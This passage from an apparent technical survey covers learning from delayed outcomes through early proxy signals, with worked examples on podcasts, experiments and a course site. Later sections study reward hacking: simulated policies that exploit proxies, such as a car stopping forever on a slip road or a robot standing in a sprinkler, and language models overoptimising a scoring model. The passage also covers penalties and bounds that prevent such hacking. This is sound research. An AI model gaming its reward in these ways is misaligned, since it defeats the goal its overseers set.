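The first two steps are *Thompson sampling*, a standard bandit method that picks each action with the probability that it is the best one, given current beliefs. An item with an uncertain value sometimes gets a high draw, so the learner keeps trying it until the value is less uncertain.

The fourth step uses a *Bayesian filter*, which can work with incomplete records. If precision is the inverse of the covariance matrix, the update for each item is

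new precision = old precision + Σ_j ℓ_j ℓ_jᵀ

with one term for each newly revealed signal. The vectors ℓ_j come from V and remove the part of a signal that the same user's earlier signals already explain. For example, if someone listened on each of the first five days because they listen to everything, their sixth day adds little information about the show.

A case with two signals shows how this works. Measure each item's early signal and true outcome in standard deviations from the average item, and let ρ be the action-level correlation between them. After n users have produced an average early signal of ȳ, and before any outcome has arrived, the belief about the item's true outcome has

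mean = ρ × n/(n + k) × ȳ

variance = 1 − ρ² × n/(n + k)

Here k is the variance among users of one item divided by the variance among items. Suppose opening rates at the course site are near 50% and typically differ between courses by 10 percentage points. Then k is 0.25/0.01 = 25, and 100 users provide 80% of the information that openings can give. With a correlation of 0.6, the variance falls from 1 to 0.71 after 100 users, but it can never fall below 0.64, however many people open the course. This learner therefore stays uncertain until it has data on who finishes, whereas one that treated opening as the goal would become certain.

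Zhang and colleagues draw the same contrast with the *Boston Globe* policy, which treated its early signals as perfect surrogates.

### What early signals are worth

To measure the benefit, Zhang and colleagues define the *value of progressive feedback*, or VoPF. It is the amount of information that early signals add about an item's true average reward, beyond what completed outcomes already provide. In their model it equals

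VoPF = ½ ln(variance using completed outcomes only / variance using early signals too)

They prove that the expected regret per user on a given day is at most

exp(−VoPF) × σ × √(2A ln A / (σ²/s² + n))

plus a small rounding error. A is the number of items, n the number of users whose full outcome has arrived, σ the standard deviation of the reward among users of one item, and s the standard deviation of the true average reward among items. Everything after exp(−VoPF) is the bound for a learner that ignores early signals, so VoPF directly measures how much they improve it.

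VoPF measures the information that would be available if every past user had tried the item, but Thompson sampling rarely shows items that look poor, so it collects much less information about them. The bound can still be proved because regret depends on how uncertain the learner is about the truly best item, and Thompson sampling shows that item often enough on average.

With unlimited early data and no outcomes yet, the two-signal case gives exp(−VoPF) = √(1 − ρ²). A correlation of 0.6 cuts the bound by only 20%, and a correlation of 0.9 by about 56%. The paper's formula for this example includes only one early observation, but the limit used here follows from the general expression above.

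These figures describe a guarantee, and the actual loss can fall faster. In the same two-signal model, the loss can be calculated exactly if all items look alike beforehand. Thompson sampling removes a share ρ² of the loss from choosing items at random, because its random draw for each item has a correlation of ρ² with the item's true value. Always choosing the item with the highest predicted outcome removes a share ρ.

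| Action-level correlation | Cut in the bound | Cut in loss, Thompson sampling | Cut in loss, highest prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5% | 9% | 30% |
| 0.6 | 20% | 36% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 56% | 81% | 90% |
| 0.99 | 86% | 98% | 99% |

Thompson sampling does worse at this stage because it sometimes recommends items with weak early signals. The benefit comes later, when outcomes arrive for those items too. A site that always recommended the item with the highest prediction might never discover a course that few people open, even if most of those who open it finish it.

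The bound is weak before the first outcomes arrive. At that point it equals √(1 − ρ²) × s√(2A ln A), while the regret from choosing at random is at most s√(2 ln A). With 200 items, the bound is better than the one for random choice only if ρ is above 0.997. It is more useful for describing how early signals and delayed outcomes combine than for guaranteeing performance in the first weeks. Simulations support using it that way, since with 20 items and 25 daily signals, the logarithm of the actual reduction in regret closely followed VoPF.

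### Podcasts at Spotify

Zhang and colleagues fitted the prior using listening records for 200 podcasts that appeared between September and December 2021. They averaged each podcast's daily listening over its users, then took the mean and covariance of these averages across podcasts as μ and Σ. For V they used the variation among users of the same podcast. They tested on another 200 podcasts, from January to March 2022. The two sets together contained 8.77 million user records, with at least 2,400 for each podcast.

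Some of the variation between the averages is chance, so this estimate of Σ contains a little of V. That hardly matters for podcasts, but it could matter for rare outcomes. Suppose true completion rates at the course site differ between courses by about 0.2 percentage points. With 5,800 users per course, the median at Spotify, about a third of the apparent variation between courses would be noise. Separating true variation from noise is the main difficulty in estimating covariance from past experiments.

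The researchers then simulated a choice among 200 podcasts using real listening records. They compared the method, which used all signals as they arrived, with a learner that waited 60 days for full results, one that used only whether people came back on the second day, and an imaginary one that had all 60 days of results immediately. The second-day learner kept losing reward at a steady rate. The waiting learner did about as badly until day 60 and then improved. The method was only slightly worse than the imaginary learner.

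In another simulation, one of 60 podcasts left each day and a new one replaced it. The waiting learner now did no better than the second-day learner over 340 days, because each podcast left at about the time its first results arrived. The new method had less than half the regret of either learner.

Spotify also ran a live test over two months, in a system with hundreds of millions of users, on a shelf of podcasts that the user had not heard before. Both versions ranked podcasts by

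chance of trying the show × expected days of listening over the next 60 days

The control version estimated the expected days only from people who had tried the show at least 60 days earlier, and gave new shows a standard value. The new version updated this estimate using the first days of listening.

| Change per recommendation seen | Recently released shows | All shows |
|---|---|---|
| Users trying the show | nearly +30% | slightly down |
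| Days of listening over 60 days | over +50% | +7% |
| Minutes of listening over 60 days | over +50% | over +10% |

The new version showed users about as many recommendations as before and recommended recent shows about as often, but it shifted recommendations from shows people soon dropped to shows they kept returning to. Across the whole shelf, long-term listening rose but slightly fewer people tried a show, so a company judging the change by first listens would have rejected it.

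This is strong evidence that early listening helps to rank new podcasts, but it supports only part of the method. The live version always used the average prediction and did no deliberate exploration, so it did not test Thompson sampling. It was compared with a system that had no specific information about how long people would stay with a new show, which is a weaker baseline than a good surrogate index. The results also count only listening that followed directly from a recommendation, and some of that listening may have replaced other listening on the app.

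The method suits podcasts better than courses for two reasons. Listening in the first ten days counts toward the 60-day total, just as early employment was part of the outcome in the GAIN study. Also, average listening across thousands of users is close to normally distributed, whereas a course with 100 users would have only one or two completions, too few for its completion rate to be close to normal. Zhang and colleagues leave efficient updates for other kinds of outcome as an open problem.

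### When the outcome is early but noisy

Sometimes the true outcome arrives as soon as the proxy and the difficulty is that it is too noisy to use alone. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, studies this case at Netflix, where "north star" means the true outcome. Chou proposes judging each experiment by a weighted average

a × estimated effect on the proxy + (1 − a) × estimated effect on the true outcome

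and launching the change if this average is significantly above zero. The weights that give the largest expected gain in the true outcome are approximately proportional to

(Σ + (1 + z²) × 2Ω/n)⁻¹ Γ

Σ is the covariance of true effects across actions, as in the podcast model, but here the actions are past experiments. Ω is the covariance among individual users, n is the number of users per group, and z is the significance threshold. Γ lists how each metric's true effect varies with the true effect on the outcome. Setting z to zero gives the ordinary Bayesian prediction of the outcome from both estimates. The significance test adds the z² term, which favours precise metrics.

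In Chou's simulation, the action-level correlation is 0.8 and significance requires z = 1.645. True effects on the proxy have a standard deviation of 1 and those on the outcome have a standard deviation of 0.1. Putting the simulation's covariances into the formula gives these weights:

| Users per group | Typical outcome effect ÷ standard error | Weight on proxy, original units | Weight on proxy, standardised effects |
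|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 93% | 99% |
| 5,000 | 1.25 | 37% | 85% |
| 20,000 | 2.5 | 11% | 56% |

The proxy gets most of the weight while effects on the outcome are smaller than their usual error, and less once they are larger. But the percentages depend on the units of measurement. In the original units, the proxy's weight at 20,000 users looks negligible, but effects on the proxy are ten times as large as effects on the outcome. If each effect is measured in its own standard deviations, the proxy still has more than half the weight.

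Relying on the proxy alone gets riskier as experiments grow. With a correlation of 0.8, a change that has no effect on the true outcome will usually still affect the proxy, and a larger experiment is more likely to detect that effect. By the simulation's figures, a proxy-only rule would launch such a change about 28% of the time with 1,000 users per group and 45% of the time with 20,000. The blended rule's error rate falls towards the intended 5% as it puts more weight on the outcome.

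Chou applied the rule to 15 Netflix experiments with 50 variants, using clicks as the proxy for plays. Clicks were about six times as sensitive as plays. At the typical size of 5 million users per group, the best weights were 52% on clicks and 48% on plays. Below about 2 million users the rule used only clicks, and at 25 million it put about 90% of the weight on plays. The blend had the highest expected return at every size, but that comparison uses the same fitted model that produced the weights, so it is not independent evidence that the rule works. Even a common outcome like plays can be so noisy that the proxy should get about half the weight in an experiment with 10 million users.

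The rule needs an estimate of both effects, so it does not shorten a six-month wait. It could help the course site once completions start to arrive, while there are still too few to base a decision on them alone.

### When new items are unlike old ones

The factored forecaster, the podcast method and the blending rule all rely on past data to estimate how well a proxy predicts the outcome. Chou assumes that new experiments come from the same distribution as old ones. Zhang and colleagues assume the same about items, and they don't guarantee that past data will produce an accurate prior.

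Suppose opening and completion rates had an action-level correlation of 0.9 across past courses. The site then adds a course with a catchy title. Its opening rate is two standard deviations above average, but its true completion rate is one standard deviation below. Once enough people have seen the course, the learner predicts a completion rate 1.8 standard deviations above average, give or take 0.44. That prediction is 2.8 standard deviations too high, more than six times the stated margin. The first full set of outcomes that could correct the error arrives after six months. By then, at 1,000 users a day, the course could have been recommended up to 182,000 times.

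Even then the correction takes time. If completion rates typically differ between courses by 0.2 percentage points, the learner would need about 30,000 final outcomes to bring its estimate down to that of an average course. With a past correlation of 0.6, it would need about 6,000, because its initial estimate would have been lower and less certain. Overstating the correlation therefore makes the prediction both less accurate and slower to correct.

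The next catchy course would cause the same mistake. The podcast method updates the posterior for each item separately and treats μ, Σ and V as known, so data on one course do not change the prior for others until somebody refits the model. Zhang and colleagues allow a different prior for each category of item, which would help if the site had recorded which titles were catchy and had enough old examples. Mann and colleagues' forecaster updates its estimate of the link as outcomes arrive, but it also has to wait for them.

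A vaguer prior would be safer but would lose most of the benefit. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the fitted prior with one that treated the 60 days as unrelated, the method did about as badly as waiting for the full results. It had the same early data but could no longer use them to predict later listening.

A small enough error in the prior causes only a small loss. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues, 2021) proves that over H decisions, Thompson sampling with a wrong prior loses at most about H²ε in reward compared with using the right prior. Here ε is the total-variation distance between the two priors, the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. But if each decision earns at most one unit, the total possible reward is only H, so the bound is useful only when ε is below about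 1/H. For a year of decisions at the course site, ε would have to be less than three in a million.

Large errors can stop the learner from collecting the data that would correct them. Cai, Namkoong and colleagues (2024), in *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data*, point out that if the model is correct and an action's prior chance of being best is below 1/T, Thompson sampling will pick that action less than once, on average, in T decisions. This saves effort when the prior is right, but a wrong prior can keep the learner from finding the best course. For example, the site might never try a difficult course with a plain title if few such courses had done well before.

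*On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* (2015) reports simulations of a learner with two or five candidate models of the world, always including the true one. When the prior gave the true model a low probability p, regret grew in proportion to √(1/p), so reducing p from 1 in 4 to 1 in 100 made regret about five times as large.

If every candidate model is wrong, more data may not help. According to *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026), Thompson sampling with two actions can then keep losing reward indefinitely. In one case, the results of each action reinforce the belief that led to it, so the algorithm settles permanently on one action, and chance determines which. In another case, its beliefs never settle.

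This is consistent with common guarantees that regret per decision will vanish. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) explains that those guarantees assume a vague prior, under which the learner tries every action often enough. The course site could get some of the same protection by showing new kinds of course to a small random share of users, whatever the prior predicts. *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward* (Lee and Kosorok, 2026) proposes choosing which outcomes to measure after seeing the proxy, which the site could also do if outcomes are expensive as well as late. Either way, the site would still need to wait six months to learn whether opening a new kind of course predicts finishing it as it did for older kinds.

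## The view that a proxy can be optimised safely close to known behaviour

A learner that corrects its predictions with real outcomes can still go wrong until those outcomes arrive. Another way to limit the harm is to restrict how far the learner may change its behaviour. On this view, the course site can aim for openings as long as its recommendations stay close to the old rule's, because its records show how openings and completions are related under that rule. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, worked out how close the new behaviour has to stay.

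### What counts as a proxy

Laidlaw and colleagues start from how people choose proxies. A designer usually imagines ordinary behaviour and picks a measurement that tracks the goal under it. For example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journey times because the two are correlated when people drive normally.

They therefore define a proxy relative to a *reference policy*, a known way of behaving such as human driving or the site's old rule. A measurement is an *r-correlated proxy* if it has a correlation r > 0 with the true outcome across the situations and actions that occur under the reference policy. *Reward hacking* occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy does worse on the true outcome than the reference policy.

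This definition excludes signals that were never related to the goal, and it sets a definite threshold for failure. It also allows a proxy to be completely wrong about situations that the reference policy rarely or never reaches. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that an earlier, stricter definition, which required a proxy to be impossible to hack, allowed only rescaled copies of the true outcome.

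At the course site, a case is a type of user paired with a recommended course. Each case has an average opening rate and an average completion rate, and r is the correlation between these two rates across cases, weighted by how often the old rule produces each case. The ceiling of about 0.15 on the correlation across individual users does not apply to r, because the rates are averages over many users.

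### Where the guarantee comes from

Let P be the proxy and T the true outcome of a case, both measured in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy. Then

T = r P + √(1 − r²) E

where E is the part of the true outcome that the proxy does not account for. Under the reference policy E has an average of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and no correlation with P.

A new policy makes some cases more common and others rarer. Let w be the factor by which a case's frequency changes, so that w = 3 for a case that becomes three times as common. The *chi-squared divergence* is the variance of w under the reference policy:

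χ² = average of (w − 1)²

The χ² divergence is zero if nothing changes and rises very quickly when rare behaviour becomes common. If an action goes from one case in 1,000 to one in two, χ² is about 250.

Averaging the formula for T over the cases that the new policy produces gives

true gain = r g + √(1 − r²) e

where g is the average of P under the new policy and e is the average of E. The site can measure the proxy gain g within days. It can't measure e without waiting for completions, but it can work out how bad e could be. The gain g equals the covariance between w and P, and e equals the covariance between w and E. Since P and E are uncorrelated, g² and e² are separate parts of the variance of w, so together they cannot exceed χ²:

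g² + e² ≤ χ²

This means e is at worst −√(χ² − g²), and therefore

true gain ≥ r g − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − g²)

The bound appears in this form in Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. The original version by Laidlaw and colleagues is (g − √(1 − r²) χ)/r. It is looser, but it is positive in exactly the same cases, namely when g is positive and

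(g/χ)² + r² > 1

The ratio g/χ is also a correlation, which measures how consistently the new policy favours cases with a high proxy. The new policy is therefore correlated with the proxy, and the proxy with the true outcome, but the new policy may still not be positively correlated with the true outcome. R-bloggers' *Correlation is not transitive, in general at least* gives the general rule that two positive correlations guarantee a positive third only if their squares add up to more than 1. In a baseball example from Significance's *correlation and causation explained*, two of the correlations between three statistics were 0.526 and 0.293, whose squares add up to 0.36, and the third was −0.096.

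Failing this test does not mean the site will lose completions. *When is correlation transitive?* explains that two variables that each correlate positively with a third tend, on average, to correlate positively with each other, even when this isn't guaranteed.

The derivation also assumes that each case keeps the same true outcome when the policy changes, which is a form of comparability. This assumption could fail if course authors noticed that the site now rewards openings and started writing catchier titles.

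### Keeping the courses with the most openings

Suppose the site has a large catalogue, shows every course equally often, and finds that opening rates follow a normal distribution. It now drops all but the courses with the highest opening rates. If it keeps a share p of them, then w is 1/p for the courses it keeps and 0 for the rest, so

χ² = 1/p − 1

g = φ(z)/p

where z is the cut-off in standard deviations and φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at that point. The last two columns of the table assume a correlation of 0.6 and give the change in completion rates, in standard deviations.

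| Courses kept | Proxy gain g | χ² | Correlation needed for a guaranteed gain | True gain if both rates are jointly normal | True gain in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 0.80 | 1 | 0.60 | +0.5 | about 0 |
| Top tenth | 1.75 | 9 | 0.81 | +1.1 | −0.9 |
| Top hundredth | 2.67 | 99 | 0.96 | +1.6 | −6.1 |

Stronger selection raises the proxy only slightly but χ² a great deal, so the correlation has to be much higher. If the correlation under the old rule is 0.6 and completion rates average 1.4% with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, keeping the top hundredth raises completion to about 1.7% in the jointly normal case but lowers it to about 0.2% in the worst case.

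In that worst case, an extreme version of the problem with catchy titles, completion rises linearly with opening across the bottom 99% of courses and then collapses in the top 1%. A single correlation cannot rule this out, but the site has more data than that in its records. In six months, the old rule would have shown the top 1% to about 1,820 people. About 25 of them would finish if those courses were only average, compared with three or four in the worst case. A site that checked would probably notice the difference, so the bound is often more pessimistic than it needs to be, given the data.

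The way a policy changes also matters. Suppose opening rates average 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the site shows each course in proportion to its opening rate. Then w = 1 + 0.2P, so g and χ are both 0.2 and their ratio is 1. Completion must rise for any positive r, by exactly 0.2r standard deviations. With r = 0.6, the gain is 0.12 standard deviations, or 0.024 percentage points, which is only about one extra completion for every 4,000 users.

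### Penalising changes in behaviour

Laidlaw and colleagues turn their bound into a goal for training. The learner maximises

proxy score − λ √χ², with λ = σ √(1 − r²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the reference policy. A weaker correlation therefore means a heavier penalty for departing from known behaviour.

Laidlaw and colleagues compare policies by *occupancy measure*, which is how often a policy brings about each combination of situation and action over time, with later moments counting for less. Their penalty, called *occupancy regularisation*, matters when actions affect what happens next. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, for instance, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each moment looks almost the same as the reference policy, action by action, but over time the patient's blood sugar moves far outside the healthy range. They prove that almost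 no penalty based only on differences between actions can guarantee an improvement in general. If each decision stands alone, as at the course site or when a chatbot gives a single answer, the two comparisons are equivalent.

In practice, the researchers don't know w exactly, so they estimate it by training a second neural network to distinguish the new policy's cases from the reference policy's. When this network gives a high probability that a case came from the new policy, w is large and the learner receives a large penalty.

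Developers of language models usually penalise a different measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It grows only with the logarithm of w, so the penalty for making a rare behaviour common is much smaller.

### Tests in five simulated tasks

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty on five tasks where optimising the proxy causes reward hacking:

- **Traffic.** The learner controls some of the cars joining a motorway. The proxy is average speed and the true outcome is commuting time. Without a penalty, a car stops on the slip road for ever, so that traffic on the motorway can keep moving fast.
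- **Pandemic.** The learner sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy omits the political cost.
- **Insulin.** The true outcome is the patient's health risk, but the proxy gives priority to the cost of insulin.
- **Language model.** A small model with 70 million parameters scores the answers as the proxy, and a model with 8 billion parameters provides the "true" score.
- **Tomatoes.** A robot waters plants on a grid. The proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, from where all the plants appear watered.

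The reference policies imitated a standard model of human driving, government lockdown strategies and an existing insulin controller. The language model's reference was a version trained on example answers, and the tomato reference was a good policy with 10% random actions added. The table gives the median true outcome over five runs, with the traffic and insulin figures in thousands. Higher values are better.

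| Task | Proxy, no penalty | Reference policy | Proxy with chi-squared penalty | Trained on true outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −57.4 | −2.28 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −29.6 | −12.26 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −599 | −72.6 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 9.16 | 16.37 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Tomatoes | 2.35 | 5.86 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The penalty prevented reward hacking in all five tasks and improved on the reference policy. It achieved about 85% of the improvement that came from training on the true outcome in the traffic and insulin tasks, but only 11% in the pandemic task. There is no such comparison for the language model because the larger scoring model could also be hacked, so the "true" score in that task is only a better proxy. Chi-squared was not the best penalty in every task, since a KL penalty on situations did better in the pandemic task, reaching −10.24.

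These results probably overstate how well the method would work in practice, because the researchers tried several penalty strengths and reported the one with the best true outcome, which someone still waiting for true outcomes cannot do. The choice mattered greatly in traffic, where a penalty a quarter as strong as the best one gave a score of −54, almost as bad as no penalty. The theory helps here because it gives the penalty size needed for a given correlation. At the strongest penalty tested, which suits a proxy with almost no correlation, traffic still improved to −1.85 and the pandemic score stayed close to the reference at −12.20. A cautious user would therefore have avoided reward hacking in both tasks but gained almost nothing in the pandemic task.

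### Preparing for the worst possible true outcome

Liu and colleagues start from the same definition but look at every true outcome that would be consistent with the measured correlation. For any policy, they work out which of these would make the policy look worst, and they train the policy to do as well as possible even then. This is *max-min optimisation*: maximise the minimum. The minimum has an exact formula, which is the bound derived above:

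r g − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − g²)

The learner is therefore penalised only for the part of χ² that g² does not account for, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues penalise all of it. The max-min penalty also becomes much heavier when the correlation is weak. When the proxy is measured in standard deviations, the penalty's strength is √(1 − r²)/r, which is 0.48 for r = 0.9 and almost 10 for r = 0.1. The strength in the earlier method never exceeds 1.

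A second version assumes that the true outcome is a weighted sum of known features, with weights that are unknown but not negative. In traffic, the features might be speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. This assumption rules out many far-fetched possibilities and shows which features would do the most damage.

Liu and colleagues repeated the five tasks and trained the earlier method again for comparison. The true outcomes were:

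| Task | Reference policy | Laidlaw and colleagues' method | Max-min | Max-min with known features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −1.00 | −0.67 | −0.75 | −0.68 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 | −9.90 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | not tested |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | not tested |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | not tested |

Max-min beat the reference policy in every task, although the earlier method did better in three of the five. In the pandemic task, the earlier method fell below the reference policy, which counts as reward hacking under that method's own definition. The second network was apparently the cause, since the same method reached −11.06 when Liu and colleagues trained that network more thoroughly.

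The gains in worst-case scores were far larger. On a scale where the reference policy scores zero, max-min raised the worst case from about −19,600 to −268 in traffic, from −5.3 million to −63 in the pandemic task, and from −1.84 to −0.10 for the language model. But the worst-case scores are all still negative, so the bound does not guarantee an improvement in any of the five tasks. The training also failed to maximise the worst-case score, because a learner that copied the reference policy would have g = 0 and χ² = 0 and would score zero, which is better than any of the trained policies.

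The version with known features reached positive worst-case scores, +0.20 in traffic and +0.65 in the pandemic task, but only when the true outcome depended on the same features as the proxy. When Liu and colleagues included the true outcome's own features, some of which the learner had never seen, the scores fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

Both methods need a value for r. Liu and colleagues tried nine values in each task and kept the one with the best worst-case score, so unlike the earlier experiments, theirs did not use the true outcome to choose r. In the four tasks for which they report all nine values, only 13 of the 36 settings beat the reference policy. Some of the worst results came from low values of r, which should have kept the learner closest to the reference policy. With r = 0.1, for example, the insulin score was −169, about twice as bad as the reference policy's. The bound does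 not predict this, so the problem is probably the training or the estimate of w.

To estimate r from data, Liu and colleagues suggest collecting true outcomes for a sample of the reference policy's cases and using the lower end of the confidence interval. If the course site found a correlation of 0.6 across 100 courses, the 95% interval would run from about 0.46 to 0.71. The lower end is too weak to guarantee a gain even from keeping the top half of the catalogue. For a proxy that predicts the true outcome, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a mean squared error of at most ε times the outcome's variance ensures a correlation of at least 1 − ε. An error of 10% of the variance would therefore ensure a correlation of at least 0.9, which is enough to guarantee a gain from keeping the top tenth of courses but not the top hundredth.

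### Stopping before the true outcome falls

An earlier approach lets the learner optimise the proxy freely at first and then stops it. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues studied small simulated worlds, such as grids and branching trees, in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They made proxies by mixing the true reward with a random one, then optimised each proxy more and more strongly. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose at first and later fell.

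The explanation is geometric. If you describe a policy by how often it produces each combination of situation and action, every policy is a point in a many-sided shape, and the proxy and the true outcome each increase in a fixed direction. As long as the angle between these directions is below 90 degrees, moving straight in the proxy's direction also raises the true outcome. But the learner eventually reaches the boundary of the shape, because no policy can take an action more than 100% of the time. It then moves along the boundary in whatever direction still raises the proxy, which may lower the true outcome.

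The rule is to stop at the first step where

proxy gain ÷ distance moved < sin θ × L

with L the proxy gain per unit of distance when moving straight in the proxy's direction. To see why, let α be the angle between the next step and the proxy's direction. The step gains L cos α per unit of distance. The true outcome's direction could lie up to θ further away on the other side, at an angle of α + θ from the step. Once that angle passes 90 degrees, the step could lower the true outcome, and this happens exactly when cos α is less than sin θ.

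The safe condition can also be written as cos²α + cos²θ > 1, which is the same test as before with the cosines of the angles in place of the correlations. Laidlaw and colleagues apply it to the whole change from the reference policy, whereas Karwowski and colleagues apply it to each step.

Early stopping prevented every fall in the true outcome in the experiments, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It loses reward because it stops as soon as any true outcome within the angle θ could get worse, even if the actual one would have kept improving. The rule depends on a correct upper limit for θ. If the real angle is larger than that limit, the learner can do as badly as it would without the rule.

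The angle gives equal weight to every combination of situation and action, including those that hardly ever occur. Commenting on the blog version of *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, John Wentworth objected that real proxies usually fail because they stop resembling the goal at all in new circumstances. His example was a British bounty on dead snakes, which led people to farm snakes. One of the researchers agreed that two rewards can seem close under the behaviour people have observed and still be far apart by the paper's measure. The later definition based on a reference policy fits the snake case better. Before there were any farms, dead snakes may well have been a good proxy for fewer live ones. That correlation still holds for the earlier behaviour, but there is no guarantee that it holds for snake farming, which was never part of the reference policy.

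### Does safety rule out the best improvements?

The main objection to all these methods is that a capable learner may find its best improvements in behaviour that is rare or absent today. Suppose the old rule shows a short practical course to one visitor in 10,000, and showing it to everybody would double the completion rate. That change has a χ² of 9,999. Even with a correlation of 0.9, a guaranteed gain would require the proxy to rise by about 44 standard deviations, which at the course site is an impossible 440 percentage points. If the old rule never shows the course, χ² is infinite and the bound rules out showing it.

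This problem is not limited to extreme cases. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for every correlation between 0 and 1, there are situations where some policy would improve both the proxy and the true outcome, but no policy can make the bound positive. The pandemic task may be a practical example, since the penalised learner achieved so little of the available improvement. In the discussion of early stopping, another reader suspected that the rule would stop too soon to be useful. Someone replied that limiting the angle excludes the most perverse true outcomes, but conceded that finding a reliable limit is an open problem.

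Defenders can answer that the proxy gives no way to tell a good new course from a bad one. The practical course and a course with a catchy title may have the same opening rate, so a rule that allowed the site to switch entirely to one would also allow it to switch to the other. The reference policy at least provides a minimum that the site knows it can achieve. That minimum is most useful when the reference policy is good. Laidlaw and colleagues show that if the reference policy is close to the best possible policy, a learner with a positive bound must be even closer. A hospital with a sound treatment protocol therefore has more reason to accept these limits than a new website whose first recommendation rule was a guess.

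The reference policy can also change over time. Karwowski and colleagues suggest collecting more information about the true reward when the stopping rule shows the current information is no longer enough, and then continuing to train. The course site could make a modest change, wait for completions, measure the correlation again under the new behaviour and use that behaviour as its next reference, though each round would take at least six months. With a correlation of 0.7, keeping the top half of its courses would guarantee a gain of at least 0.026 percentage points, and would yield about 0.11 if both rates were jointly normal.

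A small random trial would work better for the practical course. If the site showed the course to 1% of visitors for six months, it would eventually see about 25 completions at the usual rate, or about 50 if the course really doubles completion. The site could then judge the course without the bound.

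## The view that strong optimisation makes an imperfect proxy useless or harmful

Laidlaw and colleagues keep a learner close to known behaviour because a proxy's correlation with the true outcome may not hold elsewhere. Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised the better-known wording of *Goodhart's law*, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." At the course site, a learner that searches hard for courses with high opening rates will also find the courses whose opening rates are most misleading.

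Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, all of which could occur at the course site. In *regressional* Goodhart, the opening rate is partly noise, so the top-ranked courses are partly lucky. In *extremal* Goodhart, a more appealing title goes with a better course over the usual range, but the most appealing titles are clickbait. In *causal* Goodhart, keen users both open and finish courses, so getting other people to open them doesn't improve completion. In *adversarial* Goodhart, course authors learn what the site rewards and write their titles to match. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats the regressional kind as the easiest to overcome, because a learner can use Bayes' rule to discount a high score.

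Goodhart's law is an adage, and people have long used proxies successfully. There are two mathematical arguments about when the law holds. One concerns extreme errors in the proxy, and the other concerns valuable things the proxy leaves out.

### When an extreme score is mostly error

Write the proxy score U as the sum of the true value V and an error X:

U = V + X

Suppose V and X are independent, normally distributed and zero on average. Then, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) show in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the expected true value of an item with score u is

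E[V | U = u] = u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

If the two variances are equal, this is u/2. On average, half of a high score is luck, but an item with a score of 6 is still worth twice as much as an item with a score of 3, so harder selection always helps.

That conclusion depends on the error having a *light tail*, meaning that extreme errors become rare at least as fast as some exponential function. A *heavy-tailed* error exceeds x with a probability that shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the error is heavy-tailed, the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail and the two are independent, then

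E[V | U ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞

In words, the items with the very highest scores are no better on average than items picked at random. (The proof needs a condition slightly stronger than a heavy tail, which the usual examples satisfy.)

The table compares two errors, each with the same variance as the normally distributed true value, so the correlation between proxy and true value is 0.71 in both cases. One error is normal, and the other follows a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to have the density 2/(π(1 + x²)²). Each entry is the calculated average true value of the selected items, in standard deviations.

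| Items kept | Normal error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| Top half | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Top tenth | 1.24 | 1.29 |
| Top hundredth | 1.88 | 1.22 |
| Top thousandth | 2.38 | 0.53 |
| Top ten-thousandth | 2.80 | 0.24 |
| Top millionth | 3.50 | 0.05 |

With mild selection, the heavy-tailed proxy is slightly better than the other one because most of its errors are small. It does best when the learner keeps about the top 3.5%, and stronger selection then removes nearly all of the gain. In the last row, the average score is about 90, and almost all of that is error.

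If the proxy's errors are normal, an item needs a score of about 6.7 to get into the top millionth, and an item whose true value is one standard deviation above average is nearly 600 times as likely to reach that score as an average item. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the cut-off is about 60. Any item that reaches it has an extremely large error, and the better item is only about 5% more likely than the average one to have an error that is large enough.

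How much this matters depends on how many options the learner has. A site with 200 courses cannot select the top thousandth of them, so the argument is more worrying for a system that can compose any text. Opening rates also cannot exceed 100%, which limits how large their errors can be. Minutes watched and numbers of shares have no such ceiling.

A learner that knew how the errors were distributed could avoid this loss by applying the same Bayesian correction. In the heavy-tailed case, an item with a score of 3 has an expected true value of about 1.5, but an item with a score of 10 has one of only about 0.4, so the best choice is an item with a score near 3. But to learn the shape of the tail, the site would need true outcomes for items with extreme scores, and it has few such items.

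### When the correlation turns negative

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the correlation between proxy and goal among only the highest-scoring items. They call it *weak* Goodhart when this correlation falls to zero and *strong* Goodhart when it becomes negative. If the errors are normally distributed, the correlation approaches zero extremely slowly. If the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law, the correlation becomes negative.

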